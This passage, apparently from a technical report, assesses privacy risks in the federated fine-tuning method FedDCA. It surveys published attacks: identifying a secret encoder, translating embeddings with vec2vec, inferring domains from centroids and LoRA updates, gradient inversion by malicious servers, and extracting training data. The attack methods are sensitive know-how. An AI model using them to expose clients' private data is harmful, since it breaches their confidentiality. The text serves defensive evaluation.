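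All three scores may also share a component unrelated to the texts. In *mini-vec2vec*, a paper on translating between encoders, Dar (2025) found that the average vector of a collection made up roughly 30 to 70 per cent of each vector's length. If the share were half for both encoders, the two average vectors could raise every cosine between the encoders' vectors by as much as 0.25. Dar tested other encoders, so this is only a possible explanation for why the scores in FedDCA's examples are all between 0.14 and 0.19.

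A proper test would use many triples and report how often the order was right. Even a result of 50 per cent would show only that a server cannot identify the domain by comparing raw vectors from mismatched encoders, and a server could use better methods.

### Keeping the encoder secret

The FedDCA server selects centroids by computing the cosine similarity between one client's centroids and another's. These scores are meaningful only if all clients use the same encoder, as the score of 0.1829 for "hello world" shows. The variant with client-side retrieval also needs a shared encoder because a client may receive another client's centroid and must compare it with texts it has embedded itself.

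As with any secret that all clients share, a client could therefore collude with the server by revealing the encoder's identity. A client could also reveal it by accident, for example if an employee mentions the encoder's name in a support request or leaves it in public code. If each client independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 10 per cent with ten clients and 63 per cent with 100. The server's operator could also enrol a client of its own to learn which encoder is in use. Someone must tell every new member which encoder to install, and in many federations that would naturally be the server's operator.

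The operator can still guess the encoder without help from any client. Most organisations use a public encoder, and the length of the uploaded vectors narrows the candidates. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) used 13 public encoders, of which four produce 384 numbers per text, six produce 768, two produce 1,024 and one produces 2,560. A server that received vectors of 2,560 numbers could identify the encoder from that list, and one that received 1,024 would have two candidates left. Real lists are longer, and the two encoders in FedDCA's examples produce vectors of the same length. But an attacker who knows that the clients run FedDCA would start with bge-large-en-v1.5, the default that Wang and colleagues published.

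The server can then run the similarity test once for each candidate. The right encoder should give each centroid much higher scores for some public texts than the other candidates do. An encoder from an unrelated family should give only low scores, much like those in FedDCA's examples. The mismatch that Wang and colleagues present as protection thus helps the server reject wrong guesses. The server can also use the average vector that Dar describes, by averaging all uploaded centroids and comparing the result with each candidate's average over public texts. Both checks are inferences from how embeddings behave, and an organisation could measure how well they work on simulated clients in an afternoon.

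### Identifying an encoder from search results

Two papers from 2026 show that attackers can identify an encoder without seeing any vectors. Both concern search systems that embed a user's query with an encoder and return the documents with the most similar embeddings.

In Raelijohn and colleagues' experiments, the attacker sends a query and sees which documents come back, in no particular order and without scores. The documents are public, so the attacker can run the same query with each of the 13 candidate encoders and compare the results using the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If each set has three documents and they share two, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. The attacker discards every candidate whose index is below 1 and continues until one remains.

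A few random questions were usually enough to tell the encoders apart. When each query returned three documents, 1,249 of the 7,433 generated questions distinguished the encoders, and with five documents, 4,547 did. All 11 strings of random letters also distinguished them, probably because no document is an obvious match for such a string and each encoder retrieves different ones.

This attack assumes that the true encoder is on the attacker's list. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, dropped that assumption. They tested 53 encoders, of which the attacker had 19, and counted an answer as correct if it named a listed encoder or reported that the encoder was not on the list. With 20 queries, their attack, TellTail, was right every time when the system showed its full ranking. With 400 queries, it was right 94.3 per cent of the time when the system showed only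 its top three documents in no fixed order. It was still right 92.5 per cent of the time when the attacker saw only answers that a language model had written from the hidden documents.

These rates do not apply directly to FedDCA, because both attacks depend on choosing queries and observing the results. A FedDCA server that leaves retrieval to the clients cannot query their encoder, although it does hold the vectors, which these attackers never see. The attacks are more relevant when an organisation uses the same encoder elsewhere. For example, if a hospital group has a public search page built on the encoder, the server's operator can identify it by querying that page and then apply it to the centroids.

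An encoder that the attacker does not have is safe from both attacks, since TellTail can at best report it as unknown. A consortium could train such an encoder, but if it starts from a public model, the result may be too close to the original. In one test, Garra and colleagues' attack misidentified nomic-v1 as its close relative nomic-v1.5.

### How vec2vec translates vectors from an unknown encoder

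*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker can still read embeddings when the encoder stays secret and the server has only vectors. The attacker has a collection of embeddings from an encoder it cannot identify or query, and a different encoder of its own. It knows that the hidden documents are in English, but it has no text paired with its vector in the unknown space.

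The vec2vec method learns to translate vectors from the unknown encoder's space into the attacker's. It works because separately trained encoders tend to arrange texts in similar patterns, even when their coordinates are unrelated. Training can therefore search for a mapping that aligns the two patterns.

The translator consists of several small neural networks. Each encoder has an input adapter, $A$, which converts its vectors into a shared format, and an output adapter, $B$, which converts them back. A network $T$ that serves both encoders sits in the middle. If the unknown encoder is number 1 and the attacker's is number 2, translation into the attacker's space is

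$$F_1 = B_2 \circ T \circ A_1$$

which means applying $A_1$ first, then $T$, then $B_2$. The reverse translation is $F_2 = B_1 \circ T \circ A_2$. With no correct translations to learn from, training relies on conditions that any good translation should meet.

An adversarial loss makes translated vectors look genuine. Networks called discriminators learn to tell translated vectors from real ones in the target space, while the translator learns to produce vectors that they misclassify. Other discriminators do the same for the shared format. This training makes the overall distribution of translated vectors resemble the target distribution, but it does not ensure that each text ends up in the right place. The discriminators could still misclassify the translated vectors if the translator sent medical vectors to the finance region and finance vectors to the medical region.

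Cycle consistency requires that a vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started:

$$F_2(F_1(x)) \approx x$$

This stops the translator from discarding information, but it would still allow medicine and finance to be swapped, because translating back could undo the swap. Jha and colleagues therefore also penalise translations that change the pairwise similarities between vectors. If medicine is closer to biology than finance is, a swap breaks that relation and raises the loss. Finally, a reconstruction loss penalises changes to a vector when it is converted to the shared format and back into its own space.

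The conditions work only together. For one pair of encoders, the full method matched 91 per cent of texts correctly, but it matched almost none when Jha and colleagues removed either cycle consistency or the pairwise similarities.

### What the translated vectors revealed

Jha and colleagues trained most of their translators on a million texts per encoder from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. The two encoders received different texts during training. The main experiments used five encoders: gte, e5 and stella, which are based on the language model BERT; granite, based on RoBERTa; and gtr, based on T5.

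Before any translation, the average cosine between two encoders' vectors for the same text ranged from −0.03 to 0.04 when the encoders came from different families. Between gte and e5, which belong to the same family, it was 0.68, high enough for an attacker to match practically every text by raw cosine. An attacker whose own encoder belongs to the same family may therefore need no translation. With patient records embedded by gte and disease names embedded by stella, comparing the vectors directly put a correct disease among the top ten guesses for 83 per cent of the records. Translating the vectors first lowered the rate to 68 per cent.

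The harder case is an encoder from another family. The table gives averages over the 14 such combinations, with the range in brackets.

| Task | Translated vectors | Untranslated vectors | Correct encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the vector of the same text among 8,192 | 95% (82–100%) | 0% | 100% by definition |
| Name a topic of a tweet in one guess | 30% (24–37%) | 11% (4–22%) | 29% (24–34%) |
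| Name a disease in a patient record in ten guesses | 20% (9–36%) | 9% (3–20%) | 89% (76–100%) |

The matching result was measured on new texts from the same collection as the training data. A random guess would be right about once in 8,000 attempts. Jha and colleagues also tested optimal transport, an older method for pairing up two sets of points. They gave it an advantage, since both sets were known to come from the same texts, but it matched essentially none of them between families.

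The tweet results are the most relevant to FedDCA, because identifying one of 19 topics is close to domain inference. The attacker embedded the topic names and chose the one nearest to each translated vector. This worked as well with translation as it would have with the correct encoder, so keeping the encoder secret gave no protection in this test. The 30 per cent result looks low because bare topic names are poor references, and an attacker with sample texts should do better. FedDCA's domains are also broader than the tweet topics.

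The attack worked less well on patient records. The attacker chose from 2,673 disease descriptions, and a record could have many correct ones, so the 9 per cent for untranslated vectors is a fairer baseline than a single random guess. Translation did not improve on that baseline in two of the 14 combinations. The likely reason is that clinical notes differ from the Wikipedia text used to train the translators. Exact matching was also less successful on patient records, with rates between 1 and 60 per cent. A FedDCA server can reduce this problem by training on its own public medical and financial data, provided it guesses roughly which subjects to include.

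In the last experiment, Jha and colleagues passed the translated vectors of 50 company emails to a method that rebuilds text from embeddings. A language model then judged whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. For the best combinations of encoders, it found leakage in as many as 80 per cent of the emails. The reconstructions were rough. For example, an email asking for approval of an expense report came back as a garbled sentence about an expense statement. The 80 per cent figure is weak evidence that the method recovers wording, because "any information" is a lenient criterion and there is no rate for mismatched emails to show how often the judge would find leakage by chance. However, a garbled sentence about expenses still reveals the email's subject, which is enough for domain inference.

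### A hundred centroids are too few to translate

These attacks need far more vectors than FedDCA's clients upload. Jha and colleagues measured how many are needed by keeping a million vectors from the attacker's own encoder and reducing the number from the unknown encoder. This matches the attacker's position, since it can embed as many public texts as it likes. The encoders were gte and gtr, and a random guess would give a mean rank of about 4,096.

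| Vectors from the unknown encoder | Correct match among 8,192 | Mean rank of the correct match |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1,462 |
| 50,000 | 81% | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 85% | 4.5 |
| 500,000 | 92% | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 92% | 2.7 |

With 10,000 vectors, the translation was better than chance but nearly useless for finding a particular text. FedDCA's ten clients upload 100 centroids in total by default, a hundredth as many.

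Training was also unreliable. When the encoders were unrelated, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80 per cent correct matches within the allotted time, and a full run took one to seven days on a graphics processor. Attackers can repeat failed runs, but without known pairs they cannot directly check which run succeeded.

Dar's mini-vec2vec removes most of the cost. It assumes that a rotation, or something close to one, is enough to align the two spaces, and finds it in a few steps:

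1. Subtract the average vector from each collection and scale all vectors to length 1.
2. Divide each collection into 20 clusters with k-means.
3. Match the two sets of centroids by their pairwise similarities, and repeat the clustering and matching 30 times to smooth out errors.
4. Describe every vector by its similarity to the matched centroids, and pair it with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in the other collection.
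5. Compute the rotation that best fits these pairs, then refine it by finding new neighbours and fitting again.

This took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and found the correct match for 96 to 100 per cent of texts. Dar set aside 8,192 of 60,000 sentences for testing and split the rest between the two encoders, which leaves about 26,000 vectors from the unknown one. That is half of what vec2vec needed to work well, but 260 times FedDCA's default.

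The third step deserves attention because it works on centroids, which are exactly what FedDCA's clients send. Suppose that in the server's own space the similarity is 0.60 between finance and mathematics, 0.40 between medicine and finance, and 0.30 between medicine and mathematics. In the unknown space, three centroids have similarities of 0.58 between X and Y, 0.41 between X and Z, and 0.31 between Y and Z. The best fit makes X finance, Y mathematics and Z medicine, and the server has named all three without the encoder. In general, the method seeks the assignment $\pi$ that maximises

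$$\sum_{i} \sum_{j} S^A_{ij} \, S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

where $S^A$ and $S^B$ hold the pairwise similarities in the two spaces.

FedDCA's centroids are much noisier than Dar's because a FedDCA cluster contains ten texts, while Dar's 20 clusters contained about 1,300 on average. Dar also corrected early mistakes using thousands of individual vectors, which a FedDCA server does not have. A rotation in 1,024 dimensions has 523,776 free parameters, and 100 centroids contain only 102,400 numbers, so the uploads could not determine the full rotation even if the server knew which texts they represented.

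To infer the domain, though, the server only has to work out which centroids belong to which subject, not recover the full rotation, and small matching problems of this kind can sometimes be solved. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) matched the average image embeddings of ten classes, such as cats or ships, with language-model embeddings of the classes, using no known pairs. It reports matches well above chance for the great majority of models, and Ramidi and Scharp put the best result at 100 per cent. However, the classes were the same on both sides and each average covered many images, whereas a FedDCA server would have to guess the list of subjects and work with averages of ten texts.

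Other experiments suggest that success depends on how simple and how similar the two spaces are. *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that three methods that use no known pairs performed near chance when matching individual images with captions. It notes that such methods do succeed between spaces of the same kind, such as word embeddings in two languages. Two text encoders are closer to that case.

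Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) aligned small image classifiers with only 1,024 samples in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, by searching for the rotation that best fitted one network's cloud of points onto the other's. When they joined the first half of one network to the second half of another, accuracy on handwritten digits was 96.6 per cent, against 96.8 per cent when they used all 1,024 samples as known pairs. A good fit between the clouds usually meant a correct alignment, so an attacker could use the fit to choose among repeated runs. But the two networks in each pair had the same design, and the method often still needed known pairs for word embeddings.

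On this evidence, published translation methods would fail on FedDCA's default upload. None of these experiments tested whether a server could name the domain from 100 text centroids by matching their similarities, so that question is open. If all clients belong to one domain, the server would have to recognise it from the relations between its subtopics, which is probably harder than telling four domains apart.

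The protection also weakens as a federation grows. Wang and colleagues normally have each client upload as many centroids as there are clients, so 100 clients would upload 10,000 in total and 224 clients about 50,000. Vec2vec trained on individual embeddings rather than centroids, but a server could imitate centroids by averaging the embeddings of small clusters of public texts. An operator that runs several federations with the same encoder could also pool their uploads.

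### What anchor pairs change

With anchor pairs, the attacker no longer has to discover which points correspond. It can compute the best rotation directly. If the rows of $U$ are the anchor texts' vectors in the unknown space and the rows of $V$ are the same texts' vectors in the attacker's space, the rotation is the matrix $R$ that minimises

$$\| U R - V \|$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which can be solved in one step with no training. A few pairs fix the rotation only for the directions they span, but those may be the ones that separate the subjects of interest. Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested this on English and French word embeddings and found that combining a few pairs with the shape of the two embedding clouds worked much better than using the pairs alone.

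For domain inference, the server can skip the rotation. Each anchor pair contains a known text's vector in the clients' own space. With vectors for 20 medical and 20 financial texts, the server can average each group and use the averages as reference vectors in the ordinary similarity test, without learning which encoder produced them. One cooperating client could supply the 40 vectors in seconds by embedding a list of public texts.

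The server does not need the texts if it knows the domain of some clients. It can group clients with similar embeddings and label each group with the domain of a known member, because all the embeddings it compares are in the same space.

Raelijohn and colleagues reviewed six attacks that rebuild text from embeddings and concluded that all of them require either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and vectors (anchor pairs). ALGEN, for example, uses a small leaked set to align the unknown encoder's embedding space with the attacker's. An attacker with neither encoder access nor anchor pairs would first have to translate the vectors into the space of an encoder they can use.

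### Which attackers the claim survives

| Attacker | Does withholding the encoder hide the domain? |
|---|---|
| The server in default FedDCA | No, because it runs the same encoder |
| A server whose operator can guess a public encoder | Probably not, because it can test each candidate |
| A server with one cooperating client | No, because the client can supply the encoder or anchor pairs |
| A server that knows the domain of some clients | Not for clients with similar data |
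| Anyone with 50,000 or more individual embeddings from the encoder | Probably not, because translation becomes practical |
| A server or thief with 100 centroids from a private encoder, no anchor pairs and no knowledge of the clients | Yes, against the published translation methods |

The claim therefore holds best against an outsider who steals a small table of centroids with no names attached. Wang and colleagues made the claim about the server, where it holds only if the encoder is private and unrelated to any public one, every client keeps it secret, and the operator knows nothing about its own members. The last condition is hard to meet because an operator usually has contracts with the members. Instead of training a private encoder, clients could apply a secret rotation to a public encoder's vectors, but a single client could leak the rotation too.

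## Choosing where retrieval runs, and checking the traffic that remains

FedDCA's variant withholds the encoder from the server and moves the search for public instructions to the clients. Moving the search hides from the server which records match, which was its most direct evidence of a client's domain. However, clients still upload centroids for the server to choose from and send LoRA updates during training.

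### The server searches

In default FedDCA, the server embeds its public instructions with the clients' encoder and picks the matches for each selected centroid. The operator can therefore learn a client's domain without any attack, because the server logs which records matched each centroid and which client uploaded it.

The server could learn even more from the records it discards as near-copies, since these most resemble the client's own. Wang and colleagues found no pair above the cut-off of 0.7 in the medical data, so the server would have discarded nothing there.

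A client can also approximate the direction of another client's centroid. If its public instructions came from a search with that centroid, the client can embed them with the shared encoder and average the results. The client does not learn whose centroid it was.

### Clients search the web

In the variant, the server still holds all the uploaded vectors, so everything in the previous section about guessing the encoder or obtaining anchor pairs still applies.

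A web search engine takes words, but the client has a vector of 1,024 numbers, and Wang and colleagues do not specify how the client turns that vector into a query. It could search for the private instruction closest to the centroid, but that would reveal private text to the search provider. It could instead search for general terms such as "cardiology questions", download many pages and keep those whose embeddings lie near the centroid. The provider would then see the subject and a network address that may identify the hospital, but not the private text. A commercial service that accepts vectors would need the same encoder, so it would be in the same position as the default FedDCA server.

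The variant also leaks more to fellow clients. A client that receives another client's centroid has the exact vector instead of 1,000 records near it. It knows the encoder, so it can run the similarity test on the vector. If the cluster held a single instruction, the vector is the embedding of one private text. With ten clients and ten centroids each, nine in ten of the selected centroids would come from a different client if selection did not depend on origin.

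The server could prevent this by filling each client's slot only from that client's own centroids, which leaves ten candidates per slot instead of 91. Coverage would probably fall, and an organisation could measure the drop on simulated clients built from public texts.

### Clients search their own copy

The client can avoid both the server and the search provider by downloading the whole public dataset. FedDCA's four main collections contain 387,296 instructions, and the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, adds several thousand more. With 1,024 numbers per instruction and four bytes per number, the vectors take up

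$$390{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \times 4 \approx 1.6 \text{ billion bytes}$$

or about 1.6 GB, plus the text itself. Storing each number in two bytes would halve this. A client could also download only the text and compute the vectors with the encoder it already has.

This is a small burden for a client that fine-tunes an eight-billion-parameter model, whose weights alone take up about 16 GB at two bytes per number. Comparing ten centroids with every record takes about 4 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. Much larger collections do become a problem, because the vectors for 100 million records would fill about 410 GB.

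The download hides a client's interests only if every client fetches the same files. A client that saves space by downloading only the medical collection, whose vectors take up 139 MB, reveals its domain of interest to the server.

Even if clients search locally, FedDCA's coordinated selection still requires them to send their centroids to the server, which returns its choices. To avoid this upload, each client can search with its own centroids and ignore those of other clients. Wang and colleagues tested this selection rule, which they call Direct Retrieval. They ran the search on the server, but a client would find the same records by searching a local copy of the data.

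| Test | Questions in the test | Direct Retrieval | FedDCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med (medicine) | 1,089 | 72.2% | 74.5% |
| FPB (finance) | 152 | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| FiQA (finance) | 35 | 19.1% | 35.3% |
| TFNS (finance) | 299 | 67.6% | 73.3% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1,319 | 50.9% | 52.5% |

The large gap on FiQA amounts to only about six answers, because that test has 35 questions. On the other four tests, coordinated selection raises scores by 2.6 percentage points on average. Uploading no vectors means giving up that gain, which may be acceptable to many medical or legal clients.

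The performance gap also depends on how much the clients' data differ. When Wang and colleagues made the ten clients' financial data very different from one another, FedDCA scored 0.7 points higher than Direct Retrieval on FPB. When they made the data similar, the gap grew to 2.4 points, because clients searching independently tended to fetch the same public records.

### Noisy client profiles

*Privacy-Aware Adaptive Client Selection for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shams Saryazd and Gandomi, 2026) considers a different kind of retrieval, in which a system answers questions using passages from several organisations' private documents. Each client averages the embeddings of its passages into one centroid, adds random noise and sends the result to a coordinator as its profile. For each question, the coordinator scores each client on its profile's similarity to the question and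 on its past usefulness and speed. It then forwards the question to three of the ten clients, which return passages for a language model to use in its answer.

FedDCA clients could also add noise to their centroids before uploading them. The noise is meant to hide whether any one passage contributed to the centroid, but the noisy centroid can still reveal a subject shared by hundreds of passages. At the weaker of the two noise settings that Shams Saryazd and Gandomi tested, the noise vector has a length of about 0.11. If the centroid has a length of 0.3, the low end of the range that Dar found for average vectors, the noisy and exact versions still have a cosine similarity of about 0.94. The section on noise discusses how much noise would hide the subject.

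The profile is also only part of the traffic. Shams Saryazd and Gandomi stress that the coordinator and the selected clients read each question, and that the coordinator also reads the passages the clients return. Contacting three clients instead of ten cuts the number of recipients by 70 per cent, but those three still see the whole question. A dishonest client could also advertise a misleading profile to attract questions meant for others.

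The noise changed which clients the coordinator chose. Compared with the choices made from exact profiles, the average Jaccard index was 0.706 at the weaker setting and 0.571 at the stronger one. Two random choices of three clients from ten would average 0.20. Noise might disturb the choice less in a real federation. The simulation split each of two medical collections among five clients at random, so the profiles within each group were probably almost identical, and a little noise could change their order.

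The effect on answer quality is unknown. Shams Saryazd and Gandomi found flaws in their own evaluation, including a measure of retrieval quality that could not exceed 0.375, whichever three clients were chosen. The system answered 28.7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, whereas always choosing option A would have scored 64.5 per cent.

### The designs compared

| Design | The server or coordinator sees | Fellow clients may see | A search provider sees |
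|---|---|---|---|
| Server searches (FedDCA's default) | Centroids and the matching public records | Public records near another client's centroid | No provider involved |
| Server selects, clients search the web | Centroids | Another client's centroid | Search terms and the client's address |
| Server selects, clients search a full local copy | Centroids | Another client's centroid | No provider involved |
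| Clients search a full local copy and upload no centroids | Only that the client downloaded the dataset | Nothing | No provider involved |
| Noisy profiles for question answering | Noisy centroids, questions and returned passages | Questions sent to them | No provider involved |

Clients reveal the least when they search a full local copy of the data and upload no centroids, which is practical for a dataset of FedDCA's size. A federation that needs coordinated selection would have to protect the centroids, for example with encryption that lets the server compute similarities without reading the vectors. In both cases, clients still send every LoRA update to the server during training.

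### Finding the domain in a LoRA update

A server can look for the domain in an update by testing what the client's model has become better at:

1. Take the merged model that the client received at the start of the round, and measure its average loss on public texts from each candidate domain.
2. Apply the client's update and measure the losses again.
3. Name the domain in which the loss fell most.

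Some domains may be easier to improve on than others, so the tester should also train a few adapters on public texts from known domains and compare the client's pattern of changes with those of the adapters. As with centroids, the tester should include enough clients and compare the result with the rate expected from guessing.

FedDCA's design may make this test easier. A client with 100 private instructions trains on those and 1,000 retrieved ones, so about 91 per cent of its training data is public records chosen to resemble private data from the federation. Its update will therefore strongly reflect the shared domain, but may reveal less about what is specific to that client, particularly if the retrieved records match another client's centroid.

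Two papers from 2026 show that the adapter itself can contain the information. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) tries to identify the domain of an adapter's training data from the adapter alone, without any candidate datasets. It describes an earlier method, Delta Activations, which runs the same generic prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and records how the last-layer vectors shift. On models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, these shifts clustered by domain. The raw weights, flattened into one vector, clustered poorly.

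The raw weights are hard to compare because different pairs of LoRA matrices can produce the same change to the model. If the two thin matrices are $B$ and $A$, then for any invertible matrix $R$ of matching size,

$$BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$$

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by converting equivalent pairs to the same standard form. A neural network trained on the standard forms could then classify an adapter's attributes well without running the language model or using the training data. The ambiguity should matter less in federated learning, because all clients in a round start from the same merged matrices.

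Both papers study finished adapters, whereas a single FedDCA update comes from only ten training steps and so may carry a weaker signal. But the server receives updates from each client in six of the 30 rounds on average and can combine information from them. It also does not need to identify any particular training text, which *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* notes can often be done barely better than chance with large language models.

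### Estimating the mixture of topics

A server may also be able to estimate how much data a client holds on each topic. *Whispers of Data* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this for classification models. The attack relies on models recognising a class better after training on more varied examples of it.

The server first estimates the size of the client's dataset by training a simulated client on public data, doubling or halving the amount of data until the strength of its gradients matches the real client's. It then creates many simulated clients of about that size with different mixtures of classes. After each training round, it measures how accurately each simulated client's model recognises each class, and it trains a neural network to infer the mixture of classes from these accuracy histories. Finally, it gives the network the real client's history to estimate that client's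 mixture.

On AG News, a collection of news stories in four topics, the estimates assigned about 3 to 5 per cent of a client's stories to the wrong topic when the clients had uneven mixtures of topics. The best of three earlier attacks assigned 8 to 17 per cent to the wrong topic.

Adding more noise to the updates weakened the attack only slightly and greatly reduced the model's accuracy. With moderate noise, the attack misplaced about 7 per cent of the items, and the client's model was 86 per cent accurate at its own task. With much stronger noise, the attack still misplaced only about 13 per cent, while the model's accuracy fell to 50 per cent.

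These were small classifiers, and each client had 3,000 to 5,000 items with labels from a list known to the server. Instruction tuning has no such labels, so the attack does not apply directly. The loss test above is the nearest equivalent, and a server could record its results over several rounds in the same way.

### Rebuilding text from gradients

Gradient inversion tries to recover the training text itself. For language models, several attacks exploit how a layer computes its gradients. Let the rows of $Y$ be the vectors of the $N$ tokens entering a layer, $W$ the layer's weights and $Z = YW$ its output. The gradient of the loss $L$ is then

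$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = Y^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}$$

Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors. If a batch contained only two tokens and the vectors had three coordinates, all columns would lie in the plane through those two vectors, and an attacker could rule out every word whose vector lay outside it. With three tokens, the columns would normally span the whole space, and the attacker could not rule out any words.

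An attack called DAGER checks the vocabulary in this way. It can also work on LoRA, but *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) explains that a LoRA matrix of rank $r$ supplies at most $r$ gradient vectors. DAGER therefore needs the whole batch to contain no more than $r$ tokens. FedDCA uses rank 16 and batches of 32 instructions, which would normally contain thousands of tokens.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) made the approach more tolerant of noise. It adjusts a guessed vector until it lies as close as possible to the space spanned by the gradients in several layers, then picks the nearest word, instead of accepting or rejecting each word. It assumes an honest-but-curious server that knows the batch size and text lengths and receives full gradients, not LoRA updates.

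ROUGE-1 measures how many tokens a reconstructed passage shares with the original. On a four-billion-parameter model, TIGER scored 98.8 per cent on this measure for single passages of 16 tokens and 92.2 per cent for batches of eight passages. When Kalikman and colleagues added noise that had little effect on the model's usefulness, TIGER still scored 71.1 per cent on single passages and 19.4 per cent on batches of eight, while DAGER recovered nothing.

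TIGER stops working as the number of tokens approaches the length of the model's internal vectors, which is 4,096 for FedDCA's model. A batch of 32 instructions with 200 tokens each would contain more than that, 6,400 tokens. The server would also have to work from the combined result of ten training steps instead of one gradient. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues point out in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* that such multi-step updates make ordinary gradient inversion much less applicable.

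#### Attacks that target small adapters

A server that departs from the protocol can bypass the limit on tokens. In an attack by Sami and colleagues, the server distributes a corrupted base model and corrupted LoRA matrices. It gives each token position a large value in its own coordinates and makes the layers pass the token vectors on almost unchanged. Each column of one LoRA matrix then receives a gradient dominated by a single token, which the server can read off. With rank 4, each layer exposes up to four tokens, so four layers are enough for a 16-token text.

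For most of the models tested, the attack recovered such texts almost perfectly. With batches of 64 texts, it still recovered 42 to 52 per cent of the tokens. Lowering the rank did not help, because the server could use more layers.

The corrupted model is useless for the actual task, but the attack needs only one round, and the client may not look at the results until after that round. A client can block this form of the attack by obtaining the base model from its original publisher and checking that the files match. This is easy in FedDCA's experiments, which use a public base model, but harder when the server's operator supplies its own model.

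*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that an honest-but-curious server can also rebuild text from some small adapters. The attack recovered nearly all the text in batches of up to 128 passages. It depends on an adapter directly after the layer that looks up word vectors. The server uses that adapter's gradients to identify which words occur in the batch, then assembles them into sentences and checks the sentences against gradients from deeper adapters.

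Chen and colleagues note that the attack does not directly apply to other kinds of small add-on, and FedDCA's LoRA matrices have a different structure. An organisation should therefore check which weights its clients train before relying on a result for "adapters".

None of these papers shows that an honest-but-curious server can reconstruct text from a FedDCA update. The evidence that the server could infer the domain is stronger.

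### What a fellow client can extract from the merged model

FedDCA's memory-extraction test concerns what fellow clients can learn from the merged model. Wang and colleagues had all ten clients train in each of ten rounds, with between 100 and 1,000 public instructions per client. They gave the model the opening of the template used in training, up to the point where an instruction would begin, and let it continue. The score for each setting is the average over 100 outputs:

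$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \text{ROUGE-L}(I_i, I^l)$$

Here $I_i$ is a generated instruction and $I^l$ is the set of one client's private instructions. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

When clients trained only on private data, the score kept rising from round to round, most clearly for code. When public instructions were added, the score rose at first and then levelled off or fell. The amount of public data made no clear difference within a round, so any benefit from mixing it in may appear only over a long training run.

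The score is less useful for judging whether the model leaks private information. If the private instruction is "List the side effects of metformin in elderly patients" and the model writes "List the side effects of aspirin in children", the two share six words in order and score about 0.71, although the output reveals neither the drug nor the patient group.

The average can also hide a serious leak. If 99 outputs score 0.15 and one reproduces a private instruction word for word, scoring 1, the average is still only 0.1585. A tester should also report the highest scores and the number of near-copies. It would also help to score the same outputs against instructions from the same domain that no client trained on, because any medical model will produce phrases that occur in medical instructions.

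Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) used stronger attacks in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* They extracted training data from merged models with simple text generation, and larger models leaked more. They extracted more data by tracking how the merged model changed during training, which any client that keeps old copies can do.

Rashid and colleagues also found that models from intermediate rounds can leak more than the final one. They tried to extract items such as phone numbers, passwords and medical prescriptions, and counted a success only when the model reproduced the sensitive part exactly when given the surrounding text. An attacker that took part in training and altered its own copies of the model afterwards recovered up to 63 per cent of the items, or up to 71 per cent if it also tampered with the weights it sent back during training.

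These attackers had an advantage over the attacker in FedDCA's test because they knew the text around the secret. This is realistic for forms and standard letters, where the same words precede every patient number. A client with such records should test specifically whether they leak and, where possible, remove them before training.

### Why secure aggregation does not fit centroids

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any one of them. Suppose three clients want to add the numbers 5, 2 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. With 70 for clients 1 and 2, 30 for clients 1 and 3, and 50 for clients 2 and 3, the clients send

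$$5 + 70 + 30 = 105, \qquad 2 - 70 + 50 = -18, \qquad 4 - 30 - 50 = -76$$

The random numbers cancel, and the server gets the correct total of 11.

Secure aggregation suits LoRA updates because ordinary federated learning needs only their average. It stops the server from running the domain test on a single client's update, but the sum still reflects the whole group's data, so it will look medical if every client in the round is a hospital.

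The protection is weak in small groups. FedDCA normally has two clients per round, so if one colludes with the server, the server can subtract that client's update and obtain the other's. If the operator has enrolled one of the ten clients, that client has about a 49 per cent chance of sharing at least one of 30 rounds with a particular victim. If all ten clients took part in every round, an attacker would need to control nine of them to isolate the remaining client's update.

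Secure aggregation cannot protect FedDCA's centroids in the same way, because the server needs each centroid separately to calculate coverage. Suppose two clients hold the centroids (1, 0) and (0, 1), which represent unrelated subjects. Their sum is (1, 1), the same as for two clients that both hold (0.5, 0.5), so the server could not tell whether the clients cover two subjects or share one. The server also uses each selected centroid as a separate search query, and the sum of all 100 would retrieve only records near the overall average. FedHDS and FedRouter have the same problem because their servers group individual centroids.

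The server does not need to know who sent each centroid, because the coverage formula treats all centroids alike. An independent party could therefore collect and shuffle them before passing them on. The server would still learn which subjects occur in the federation, but it could not link a centroid to a hospital unless the centroid's content identified its source.

Clients could also send counts instead of centroids. The server could publish reference vectors from its public data, and each client could count how many of its texts lie closest to each one. With secure aggregation, the server would see only the total counts, which it could use to identify common topics in the federation and choose public records for everyone. This would be a different method from FedDCA, and someone would have to test how much of the accuracy gain it keeps.

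## Testing whether text can be rebuilt from embeddings and centroids

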